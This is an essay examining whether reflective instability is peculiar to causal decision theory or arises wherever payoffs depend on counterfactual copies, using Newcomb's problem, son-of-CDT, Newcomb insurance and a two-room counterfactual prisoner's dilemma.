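# Is reflective instability a fault of causal decision theory, or does it arise wherever payoffs depend on counterfactual copies?

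## What is reflective instability, and which theories are accused of it?

A decision theory is an account of how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. It is reflectively unstable if an agent who follows it, and who could change how she decides, would have reason by the theory's own standard to replace it. Critics press this charge hardest against causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. A follower of CDT who sees certain problems coming would pay to bind herself to an act that will be wrong by CDT's standard when the time comes to act. The critics conclude that a theory its own followers would discard cannot be the right account of rational choice. Some defenders answer that the instability comes from the problems themselves, in which somebody predicts the agent's behaviour and pays her accordingly, sometimes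 based on what she would have done in circumstances that never arose. They hold that followers of any theory would plan one thing and do another in such problems.

### The theories and Newcomb's problem

The theories in dispute all rank acts by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if the agent performs the act. The theories disagree about what "if" means in this definition.

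Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and which takes its name from the physicist William Newcomb, is the usual place to see this. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor, meaning someone who forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs by the forecast, has already acted. If the predictor expected one-boxing, the million is in the opaque box; if she expected two-boxing, the box is empty. The agent knows all of this. The payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* tabulates them, are these:

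| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as evidence. The agent should choose the act that, taken as news, gives the highest expected value. With P(s | a) for the probability of a state of the world s given that she performs act a, and u(a, s) for the value of the result, the evidential value of an act is

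V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the predictor a record of 99% accuracy. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box.

CDT holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence. In the version due to David Lewis, the value of an act is

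U(a) = Σₖ P(k) · u(a, k)

where each k is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The probability of k carries no condition on the act, and that is the whole difference between the two formulas. In Newcomb's problem the hypotheses come down to whether the box is full. If p is the probability that it is, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth the same plus $1,000, whatever p may be. So a follower of CDT takes both boxes, and since a good predictor will have seen that coming, she usually goes home with $1,000.

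That seems to count against CDT, but another case favors it. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. If an agent who would enjoy smoking smokes, she gets evidence that she has the lesion, but abstaining would do nothing for her health. EDT in its plain form still recommends abstaining. Most people find that absurd, and CDT explains why, since her choice has no effect on her chance of getting cancer.

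Yudkowsky and Soares present functional decision theory (FDT) as an improvement on both. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. They illustrate this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to suppose that one shows 7336 and the other shows something else. A competent predictor's model of the agent is related to her in the same way, so when she imagines two-boxing, she has to imagine the forecast changing to match.

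CDT and FDT are formally similar. Each alters one variable in a model of the world and lets the change spread to whatever depends on it. CDT alters the physical act, while FDT alters the output of the decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem FDT yields the same $990,000 and $11,000 as EDT, but its followers smoke in the lesion case, because a lesion does not model anybody's reasoning. FDT relies on a notion of dependence that nobody has fully spelled out. It needs an account of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that how to derive one may be the theory's largest open problem.

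In updateless theories, the agent chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation she might meet, instead of a single act. She picks the policy that looked best before any evidence arrived and follows it whatever she observes. Followers of EDT and CDT first update their probabilities on what they have seen, then rank the acts still open to them. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit the updateless approach to Wei Dai's 2009 work and name the philosopher David Gauthier as a forerunner.

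In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing that bears on the contents of the opaque box, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. The two differ in a variant where both boxes are transparent and the predictor supplies the million if and only if she predicts that the agent, *on seeing both boxes full*, would leave the $1,000 behind. One policy is "leave the $1,000 if the million is there, take both boxes if it is not". An updateless agent compares such policies as if it had not yet looked in the boxes.

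FDT is not sharply distinct from updateless choice. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses among policies. Even their simpler formula treats an observation as an input to the decision procedure rather than as grounds for revising the agent's probabilities.

### Reflective stability and the mismatch

The idea behind the charge against CDT goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision method is itself a decision problem, so the method being examined can be applied to it. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, uses this idea to define a "self-recommending" decision rule. A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns an available act to every possible decision problem. Given an agent's beliefs and values, one can work out which comprehensive strategies describe what a follower of the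 rule would actually do, and which ones the rule ranks highest. The rule is self-recommending from that agent's perspective if the strategies that describe its followers are among those it ranks highest.

Reflective stability applies the same idea to agents who can change their decision procedure. A theory is reflectively stable if agents who follow it would choose to keep it. Stability comes in degrees, since a theory's followers may choose to keep it from most perspectives but not from a few.

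Stability is a property of a whole theory. In a single problem, one can observe a mismatch between the choice an agent would precommit to and the choice she makes in the situation. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act or policy. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, a follower of CDT would bind herself to taking one box if she could do so before the forecast, but otherwise she takes two. An agent who foresees a mismatch and can easily rewrite herself has a motive to do so, which is how a mismatch in one problem makes the theory unstable.

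The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the contrary ideal in his blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. One might expect that if an agent is sure she will follow a plan, it is rational for her to choose it exactly when it is rational to carry it out step by step. Schwarz assumes that the agent revises her beliefs by the standard rule of conditionalisation, knows that she does, and knows that she will choose rationally at each point. If there is still a mismatch under these conditions, the ideal fails, and neither confusion nor weakness of will can explain why.

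A mismatch can also arise without a predictor. The essay *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* describes a game in which players draw balls from one of two urns and may then take a bet. They all agree beforehand to refuse the bet, because its expected reward is negative. But a player who draws a green ball should now assign a probability of 9/10 to its having come from the urn with 18 green balls rather than the urn with two, and the bet may look attractive at those odds. If the players then change their minds, they lose money by the standard they had all agreed on. The essay calls this reflective inconsistency. The pressure to switch comes from learning something, and nothing in the game as described depends on how CDT differs from EDT.

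Critics and defenders of CDT agree that it shows a mismatch in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the mismatch damning because they think the correct theory should endorse its own use. But they also report that two causal decision theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the inconsistency over time and regard it as rational. It remains an open question how many other theories show the mismatch and how much, if at all, it counts against a theory.

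Reflective instability is easily confused with two related problems. The first, decision instability, arises within a single deliberation, when an act looks worse the more inclined one is to choose it. In the standard example, Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death will be waiting in whichever city a reliable forecast said he would be in. The more he leans towards Aleppo, the safer Damascus looks, and vice versa.

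Newcomb's problem does not produce this instability. Armendt (2019) observes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that a follower of CDT can deliberate and settle on taking both boxes. She grows confident that she will two-box and therefore that the opaque box is empty, and neither belief makes one-boxing look any better. Her decision is stable when she makes it, but it differs from the one she would have bound herself to a week earlier.

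A change in what someone values can also make her plans conflict with her later actions. Meacham imagines someone who values only the happiness of sentient beings but expects to care only about money later. She would willingly restrict her future choices, but that is no objection to her decision theory, because those choices would serve different ends. He treats two other cases the same way. In one, a person knows that she will forget how a coin landed before she can bet on it. In the other, a drinker avoids a bar because he doubts that he will keep his resolution.

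Meacham considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalisation, keep the same values and follow their rule without lapses, because any theory produces mismatches once an agent's aims or memory may shift. He argues that even with this restriction, EDT, like CDT, sometimes fails to recommend itself. Soares and Fallenstein also say that EDT suffers from a similar instability, but they state this in one sentence and give no derivation.

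### Where the copy is

Every problem built on prediction involves something that decides as the agent does, loosely called her "copy" in the literature. The word covers different arrangements, and the differences may affect the argument.

The copy may be a real person elsewhere whose choice actually happens. In the prisoner's dilemma with a psychological twin, two people who reason exactly alike sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, they get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Lewis showed in 1979 that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast. Theorists disagree only about whether the agent has any influence over the twin's choice. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defence of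 FDT, argues that she does, because in choosing her own act she controls the algorithm that both of them implement.

A predictor may also create a copy of the agent by simulating her to make the forecast. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that an agent in Newcomb's problem should then perhaps give some probability to being the simulation herself, a possibility that the twin case lacks. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so CDT might favour one-boxing on strictly causal grounds. But predictors need not simulate the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a predictor that uses a mental model or notes on scratch paper, and it would be a stretch to say that an agent might be a set of notes.

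A counterfactual copy is the agent as she would have been had events gone otherwise. The copy never exists, but a predictor may base the agent's payoff on what the copy would have done. In the game with two transparent boxes, for example, suppose the agent is disposed to take both boxes whenever she sees them full. The predictor foresees this and withholds the million, so she finds one box empty because of what she would have done had it been full. In counterfactual mugging, a coin toss decides which of two situations comes about, and the payoff in one depends on what the agent would have done in the other.

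The boundaries between these arrangements depend partly on how the predictor works. If the predictor found out how the agent would treat two full boxes by simulating her in front of them, then a copy that would otherwise have been purely hypothetical has actually existed. When a problem doesn't specify the predictor's method, it is unclear which kind of copy the problem contains.

### The two positions

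With these distinctions in hand, the dispute reduces to a pair of claims that a worked example could overturn.

The claim against CDT is that it alone shows the mismatch. This is false if there is even one problem in which a follower of EDT, FDT or an updateless theory would precommit to one choice and then make another, despite having constant values, sound memory and no lapses. Some of CDT's sharpest critics, including Soares and Fallenstein, believe something weaker. The strong claim is still worth stating because the familiar use of Newcomb's problem against CDT, in which EDT's followers get rich, can easily leave the impression that only CDT has the defect.

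Defenders of causal decision theory claim that every theory shows the mismatch once payoffs depend on counterfactual copies. The claim has to be limited to theories that rank options by some kind of expected value, since a rule that ignored consequences would not be evidence for or against it. It fails if, in such problems, followers of even one of these theories reliably do what they would have bound themselves to do.

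In an older defence, from 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne also blamed the situation. They argued, in a passage that Meacham quotes, that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Their argument was about agents who cannot commit themselves, not about payments that depend on counterfactual copies, and one can accept it without believing that every theory produces a mismatch.

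The two claims cannot both be true, since problems with counterfactual copies can be described, but both could be false. For example, EDT might share CDT's instability in some problem, while an updateless theory avoids it even when the copy is purely counterfactual.

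## How does causal decision theory come to plan one thing and do another?

Suppose an agent learns at 7:00 a.m. that she will face Newcomb's problem. At 7:30 a predictor who is right 99% of the time will examine her and either fill the opaque box or leave it empty. At 8:00 she will choose.

At 7:00 the forecast has not yet been made, so her acts can affect it. If she follows CDT and can bind herself, binding herself to one box is therefore worth $990,000 and binding herself to two is worth $11,000. EDT yields the same figures for the acts of taking one box and taking two, but she reaches them by purely causal reasoning, because binding herself helps cause the forecast.

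By 8:00 the box is either full or empty. If p is her probability that it is full, the comparison looks like this:

| Time | What she can still influence | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | The forecast, and so the contents of the box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 8:00 | Only how many boxes she takes | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

She applies the same standard in both rows, asking which act has the best expected effects. She wants the same money at 8:00 as at 7:00, and she has learned nothing in between that she did not expect to learn. The only change is that she can no longer influence the forecast.

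In Yudkowsky's example from *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, the agent might pay $100, or even $100,000, at 7:00 for an assistant who will threaten to shoot her unless she leaves the $1,000 behind. If she unexpectedly gets the chance later, she will pay another $100 to make the assistant go away, even if she believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty. If the box is empty and she paid the lower fee, she goes home with $800, $200 less than if she had never hired anyone.

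A follower of CDT needs the assistant because a resolution alone would not be enough. Meacham says "binding" could mean either an extra act that leads directly to a plan's outcome or the willpower to carry out whatever one has planned. Willpower doesn't help here. If she resolves at 7:00 to take one box and keeps that resolution at 8:00, she has stopped following CDT, so she needs something that removes her later choice.

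Defenders of CDT can accept all of this. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit herself to one box before the prediction should do so. But he adds that she then makes no decision at 8:00, because she has turned her later self into an automaton that executes the plan. On his view a rational agent may end up taking one box but can't rationally decide to.

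### What a follower of CDT would turn herself into

An agent who can rewrite her own decision procedure can commit to a plan without an armed assistant. She can permanently install whatever procedure CDT ranks highest at the time of the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this new procedure, called son-of-CDT, would not be free of CDT's troubles.

Their first case is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of it. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent may rewrite itself at time 1. At time 2 someone copies it. At time 3 the original and the copy may each rewrite themselves, and at time 4 they play.

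At time 1, an agent that follows CDT has good reason to turn itself into a cooperator. The copy will inherit the change, so the rewrite causes both to cooperate, and the agent can expect 2 instead of 1. If the agent misses this chance, then by time 3 the copy already exists and won't inherit any change. The two are still bound to act alike, but neither causes the other to do anything. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent sees no reason to rewrite itself. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

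Soares and Fallenstein describe this as a drift in the agent's "optimization target", meaning its preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. The preferences stay the same, but what the agent thinks would happen changes, because at each moment it holds fixed everything its present act can't affect, and more things fall into that category as time passes. At time t, a CDT agent would want to stop the drift by committing to do, from then on, whatever would have been best by the causal reasoning available at t. An agent rewritten in this way would do well in any Newcomb-like problem that begins after t, but no better than before in problems that began earlier.

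Yudkowsky states the same result in terms of when the predictor gathered information about the agent. Suppose the agent rewrites herself at 7:00 and a predictor makes a forecast at 9:00. If the forecast is based on a scan of her brain at 8:00, she will want her later self to take one box. If it is based on a scan at 6:00, she will want her later self to take two. This is peculiar, since a good predictor who scanned her at 6:00 would have foreseen the rewrite and would expect the same behaviour as one who scanned her at 8:00. Yudkowsky reports that logical decision theorists, who favour FDT and its relatives, generally take son-of-CDT to be a hybrid that follows their theory for correlations formed after 7:00 and CDT for correlations formed before.

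Being stuck with the old correlations could be expensive. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who holds a computer virus that would cost the researcher and a wealthy artificial agent $150 million each. The agent can stop the virus by paying $100 million. The cautious researcher will release it only if confident that the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, an agent that follows CDT pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If the agent had foreseen the threat before the researcher obtained its source code, it would have bound itself to refuse, and the researcher would not have released the virus.

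In the version that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code, and the agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent won't bind itself to refuse payment, although that still seems the obvious move because the researcher could predict it from the original code. The agent reasons that the forecast depends on its original code, so nothing it does now can affect it. If the researcher predicts that it will refuse, it gains nothing by binding itself. If the researcher predicts that it will pay, the virus is coming anyway, and binding itself would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. The researcher foresees that the agent will reason this way and releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of being blackmailed would pay up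 to $49 million to *avoid* being made immune to the threat.

Meacham illustrates the limit with a predictor who makes the forecast before the agent is born. She can't act before the forecast, so even if she can bind herself to any future choice, she takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A participant on an online forum objected to this account of son-of-CDT. The participant imagined a follower of CDT whose only aim is to make paperclips and who can hand control to a successor. One candidate is the hybrid, and another follows logical decision theory throughout. The objection was that the agent should choose the second, because it will collect more from predictors who made their forecasts before the handover, and so will make more paperclips. The reply was that this reads "choose what causes the most paperclips" too loosely. When the agent evaluates the candidates, it treats forecasts already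 made as fixed, and given any fixed forecast the second candidate earns $1,000 less. The objector then conceded having assumed that appointing a successor would make the predictor revise the forecast and refill the box. If it did, the appointment would cause the gain, and CDT would favour it for that reason.

The reply seems right to me as an account of CDT's reasoning, but it leaves another difficulty.

 

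How a follower of CDT would rewrite her own decision procedure also depends on which problems she expects to face. Schwarz illustrates this with Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon who fills them has tried to detect what the agent would do in the *original* Newcomb's problem, and puts in the million only if she would take two boxes there. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge case. Someone disposed to take one box in the original gets $1,000 from it, and someone disposed to take two gets $1,001,000. If the forecasts are infallible and an agent will face exactly one of the two problems, committing herself to one box in the original has the higher expected payoff only if her probability of facing the original exceeds a threshold slightly above one half. So "take one box whenever the forecast comes after the rewrite" is too simple a description of son-of-CDT. Soares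 and Fallenstein give a safer one, on which the new procedure carries out whatever CDT judged best at the moment of the rewrite, given the agent's beliefs then.

### Newcomb insurance

In all of these cases, a forecast, a copying or a theft of code fixes something between the plan and the act. A case from Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which Weirich's (2015) review describes as a defence of EDT, suggests that this timing does not fully explain the mismatch, because the forecast there precedes both of the agent's choices.

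In Newcomb insurance, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box and nothing otherwise. The agent is almost certain that the prediction is right. First she takes one box or two. Then, before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins her $25 or loses her $75, and betting that it was wrong wins her $75 or loses her $25.

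The first four rows of the table give the payoffs. The last two cover a variant from Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, in which the agent may also let a fair coin decide how many boxes she takes. The predictor can foresee that she will toss the coin but not how it will land, so those rows show average payoffs.

| Plan | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
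| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

In the version without the coin, we can work backwards from the bet. The agent trusts the predictor, so she will bet "right". Knowing this at the first stage, she compares the first and third rows. If she is confident that the box is full, one box is better, at $125 against $25. If she is confident that it is empty, two boxes are better, at $25 against −$75. Either choice confirms the belief that supports it, so a follower of CDT ends up in the first row or the third.

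Each of these is a bad plan by CDT's standard. Whether the box is full or empty, taking two boxes and betting "wrong" beats the first row by $50, and taking one box and betting "wrong" beats the third row by $50. Ahmed uses this against the usual argument for taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is that one should not choose an act if one knows that some identifiable alternative would have left one better off. He argues that whatever motivates this principle for single acts also motivates it for sequences of acts. Since followers of CDT violate it for sequences, he thinks they are not entitled to appeal to it for single acts.

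Schwarz distinguishes two properties of a plan. A plan is *choosable* if someone choosing directly among all the available plans could rationally choose it. It is *implementable* if the agent could rationally follow it at each step. The ideal of harmony between planning and acting implies that every choosable plan should be implementable here, because the agent's aims are stable and the agent learns nothing relevant between the stages.

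In the version without the coin, this expectation holds only because no plan is choosable, which leaves the agent undecided. If she settles on taking one box, she should think that the opaque box is full, which makes it better to take two and bet "wrong". If she settles on taking two, she should think that it is empty, which makes it better to take one and bet "wrong".

If she plans to toss the coin and bet "wrong", the box is equally likely to be full or empty, so the plan is worth $75, and at those odds no other plan is worth more. Each of the other five plans looks worse than some alternative once she adopts it, so this is the only plan she can rationally choose. But if she faces the stages separately, she can settle on taking one box, expecting to find it full, bet "right" and collect $125. She could also toss the coin and bet "wrong", but that is worth only $75. Schwarz favours a "best-equilibrium"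 version of CDT, which says that when several choices would each look best once made, the agent should make the one with the highest expected value. By that standard she must take one box, so she can't rationally carry out her plan to toss the coin, even though it was the only plan she could rationally choose.

A second case of his, Two Buttons, gives the same result without a coin. The agent decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another. If the predictor expected her to press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If the predictor expected anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. Pressing both is the only choosable plan. If she intended to press only the first, she would expect $12 and see that pressing neither would get her $15. Once she has pressed the first button, though, she can no longer press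 neither. She now expects $12 if she leaves the second button alone, which is better than the $10 she expects if she presses it as planned.

These cases add less to the charge against CDT than they first appear to, partly because they depend on the best-equilibrium rule. On a more permissive version of CDT, any choice is rational if it looks best once made, so the agent may toss the coin and bet "wrong" after all. Schwarz proves that on this version every choosable plan is implementable, given some assumptions. The main assumption is that the agent always knows what she would go on to do after each act now open to her.

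The other reason is that the agent in the coin case has no motive to bind herself. She expects $125 if she takes the stages one at a time and $75 if she must choose a whole plan. Schwarz explains that an agent who controls both choices at once can't settle on taking one box, and the predictor, foreseeing this, is less likely to fill it. For any given contents of the box, the coin plan does at least as well as what she actually does, but controlling both choices makes the box likely to contain less. She plans one thing and does another, but CDT gives her no reason to want a different decision procedure.

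### Paying to be spared a choice

Other sequences do cost the agent money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who offers two boxes on Tuesday for $1 each. The buyer may take at most one. On Sunday the seller put $3 into each box she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A buyer who follows CDT treats the contents as fixed. He knows that at least one box holds money, so he must assign at least one of them a probability of 0.5 or more of holding money. The expected gain from buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys.

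On Monday the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead, and that whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of holding the $3. He therefore values the sale at 0.25 × $3 − $1, or −$0.25, and pays the $0.20 to cancel it. He has lost money for certain, though he could have kept all of it by refusing both offers. The forecast was already fixed on Monday, so its timing can't explain why he pays. He pays because on Monday he predicts his purchase as he would any other fact about the world, whereas on Tuesday he chooses it.

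Ahmed (2018) gives a general diagnosis in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*. When a follower of CDT evaluates an act, she ignores whatever it would indicate about things it does not cause. Once she has performed it, she uses it as evidence in her next decision. Ahmed concludes that one can always build sequences of choices that exploit this difference, and that CDT is therefore wrong. He blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are contemplating, from which they may disregard connections that any observer can see.

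The permissive version of CDT still plans one thing and does another in a case that Gallow gives in *Escaping the Cycle* and also put to Schwarz in a comment in September 2021. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle, with A following C. A reliable predictor has already predicted which box the agent will end up with, and has left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and put a bill for $100 in the one after that. Suppose the agent holds A and believes with probability x that she will keep it. Keeping it is worth 100x − 100 dollars and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60, so she pays whatever x is. She then finds that her new box is empty, and she has lost $60. In advance she would have rejected any plan to pay, because she could have picked that box for free at the start.

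Schwarz replied that the agent should keep her box if the predictor can't foresee how she picks when she has no reason to prefer one box to another. In that case all three forecasts are equally likely, and paying the fee gains her nothing. If the predictor can foresee it, he agreed that she has to pay, and he called the case "still worrying". Gallow himself argues that the apparent inconsistency disappears once causalists properly understand when one decision counts as part of a larger one.

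### Are later acts the agent's own?

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz defends CDT in these cases by arguing that an agent should treat her future acts like the acts of another agent. When she chooses boxes in Newcomb insurance, she has no direct control over how she will bet. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better by both cooperating, but neither could have brought that about alone, and it would be absurd to call each player's choice irrational for that reason. Likewise, the first and fourth rows of the table differ at both stages, so no single choice takes the agent from one to the other. If she takes two boxes instead of one, she will still bet "right" afterwards, and she will get $25 rather than $175.

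He concludes that the planning perspective misdescribes her situation, since it treats her as controlling both choices when she only ever controls one. The principle behind two-boxing is that she should make the most of the decision in front of her. He thinks this idea doesn't support Ahmed's principle for sequences, and even explains why that principle fails.

The reply has an awkward consequence, which Schwarz himself points out. In the version without the coin, the agent's desires and her beliefs about the world may be the same at both stages. Yet CDT favours betting "wrong" if she makes the two choices simultaneously, at least where the predictor can't foresee how her indecision will resolve, and betting "right" if one choice comes a moment after the other. Schwarz accepts this because the cases really do differ in whether she controls both choices at once. That will be hard to accept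 for someone who thinks of a plan as something one person makes and carries out, rather than as a forecast about a series of successive agents.

Either way, the reply explains the mismatch without removing it. The agent who hires a gunman at 7:00 to control her at 8:00 is already treating her later self as another person, whose choice she would pay $979,000 to prevent. So CDT does produce the mismatch, and the simplest example doesn't depend on a disputed rule about equilibria. But that example doesn't show that only CDT produces it. The forecast in the example is about a choice the agent actually makes, and followers of EDT and FDT take one box at 8:00, as they would have planned to at 7:00. Whether they would still follow their plans if the forecast were about a choice in some other game is an open question.

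## What happens when each of two games pays according to play in the other?

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the same choice that the agent later makes. A coin toss can make these two different choices. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to room H on heads and room T on tails. In either room, she may give up $100. She then receives $1,000 if a predictor forecast that she would have given up $100 in the *other* room. She knows the rules and which room she is in, but she learns the forecast only after choosing. The coin is tossed only once, so the person in the other room is a counterfactual copy.

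Chris Leong and a writer who goes by Cousin_it independently devised a game of this form, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. The online reference entry *counterfactual mugging* describes it with a prize of $10,000. A prize of $1,000 makes it easier to see how strong the link between the two rooms must be.

### Two rooms and an unseen forecast

Suppose that the predictor never errs, and that an agent who wants to bind herself can do so before the predictor makes the forecast. Her four possible policies pay as follows:

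| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give in both rooms | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Give in room H only | −$100 | $1,000 | $450 |
| Give in room T only | $1,000 | −$100 | $450 |
| Give in neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, she would bind herself to giving in both rooms, and she would then leave with $900 however the coin lands.

Now suppose she enters room H without having bound herself. The predictor has already made the forecast about room T. If p is the probability that it was favourable, keeping the $100 is worth 1,000p dollars and giving it up is worth 1,000p − 100, so a follower of CDT keeps her money whatever p is. She would do the same in room T, and because the predictor knows this, she gains nothing. Before the toss she would have paid up to $900 for a way to bind herself.

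For the person in either room, the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. She gets $1,000 if she keeps her money and her copy would have given, $900 if both give, and $0 if neither does, and she loses $100 if she alone gives. Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, found two Newcomb problems "side by side, one per prisoner". The two-room game has one per room, but the agent only ever faces one of them.

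In room H, the choice of someone who follows EDT depends on whether giving there is evidence that she would have given in room T. Let g be the probability of a favourable forecast if she gives, and k the probability if she keeps her money. Giving is worth 1,000g − 100 and keeping is worth 1,000k, so she gives if g − k is more than 0.1.

That condition is easy to meet. Suppose she thinks that, whatever she does, there is a probability q that she would have done the same in the other room. With a perfect predictor, g is q and k is 1 − q, so she gives if 2q − 1 is more than 0.1, that is, if q is above 0.55. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, g − k shrinks to 0.98 × (2q − 1), and the threshold for q rises to about 0.551.

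Since the rooms differ only in the letter on the door, a high q seems reasonable. But changing the prices can weaken the link. Suppose giving costs $100 in room H and $200 in room T. Giving in both rooms is still the best policy, with an average of $850. However, plenty of people might pay $100 but not $200, so the agent's choice in one room is weaker evidence about what she would do in the other. In room T she also needs a difference of 0.2 before giving is worthwhile. If she is already certain what she would have done in the other room, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast, and she keeps her money, as a follower of CDT would.

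FDT is harder to place because an agent who follows it both treats her choice as the output of a procedure and does not update on what she observes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate the two ideas in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* by defining a version of FDT that does update, which they believe is new to the literature.

A follower of this updating FDT accepts that she is in room H and asks what would be different if her procedure had a different output. If a single computation determines her choice in both rooms, changing its output changes both choices, so she gives, just as she would cooperate with a twin. But if the letter on the door is one of the procedure's inputs, the procedure has a separate output for each room. FDT still lacks the account of logical dependence needed to determine whether the two outputs would vary together.

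In a game with a purely counterfactual copy, a follower of EDT who sees a strong link between the rooms does what she would have bound herself to do. So a payoff that depends on such a copy does not by itself produce a mismatch in every theory.

### Money in plain view

Now suppose the agent can see the prize before she chooses. Before she enters a room, the predictor puts $1,000 on a table there if it predicts that she would give up $100 *after finding money in the other room*. These predictions are right 99% of the time. She may take whatever is on the table whether or not she gives up the $100.

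This arrangement is an invented illustration. It is modelled on the game with two transparent boxes, which MacDermott and colleagues call Transparent Newcomb. The policies worth comparing are these:

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give on finding money in either room | 0.99 × $900 = $891 | $891 | $891 |
| Give on finding money in room H only | 0.01 × $900 = $9 | 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 | $499.50 |
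| Never give | 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 | $10 | $10 |

Also giving in an empty room would only lower the first average to $890. An agent who could bind herself before the forecast would therefore choose to give whenever she found money, and would pay up to $881 to be able to.

Once she is in room H and sees the money, she will have $1,000 if she keeps her $100 and $900 if she gives it up. A follower of CDT keeps it, as she did in the game with the unseen forecast, but now a follower of EDT keeps it too. Giving may still be excellent evidence that she would have given in room T, and so that the predictor made a favourable forecast, but that evidence no longer matters because she can see the money. The probability that it is there is 1 whether she gives or not, so the difference g − k, which had to exceed 0.1, is zero. A follower of updating FDT also keeps her $100, since she too holds fixed that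 the money is on the table.

Followers of all three theories therefore do badly. The predictor foresees that they would keep the $100, so they walk into an empty room 99 times out of 100.

MacDermott and colleagues find the same pattern in Transparent Newcomb, where the sums are larger. Followers of CDT and EDT both take two boxes when they see the million, and can expect $11,000. If they could commit to leaving the $1,000 whenever they see the million, they could expect $990,010, so followers of either theory would make that commitment.

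An updateless agent gives, because she chose her policy as if she had not yet seen the table, and the policy of giving on finding money was worth $891. That can look perverse to someone with $1,000 in front of her. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a milder form of this worry about the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Their FDT agent is nearly sure that she takes one box and so nearly sure that the box is full, which might seem a reason to take both. They reply that she could take both only if the FDT algorithm had a different output, and other things would then differ too, much as elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. In the game with visible money, the agent has to apply this reasoning to what she can see, which is much harder to accept.

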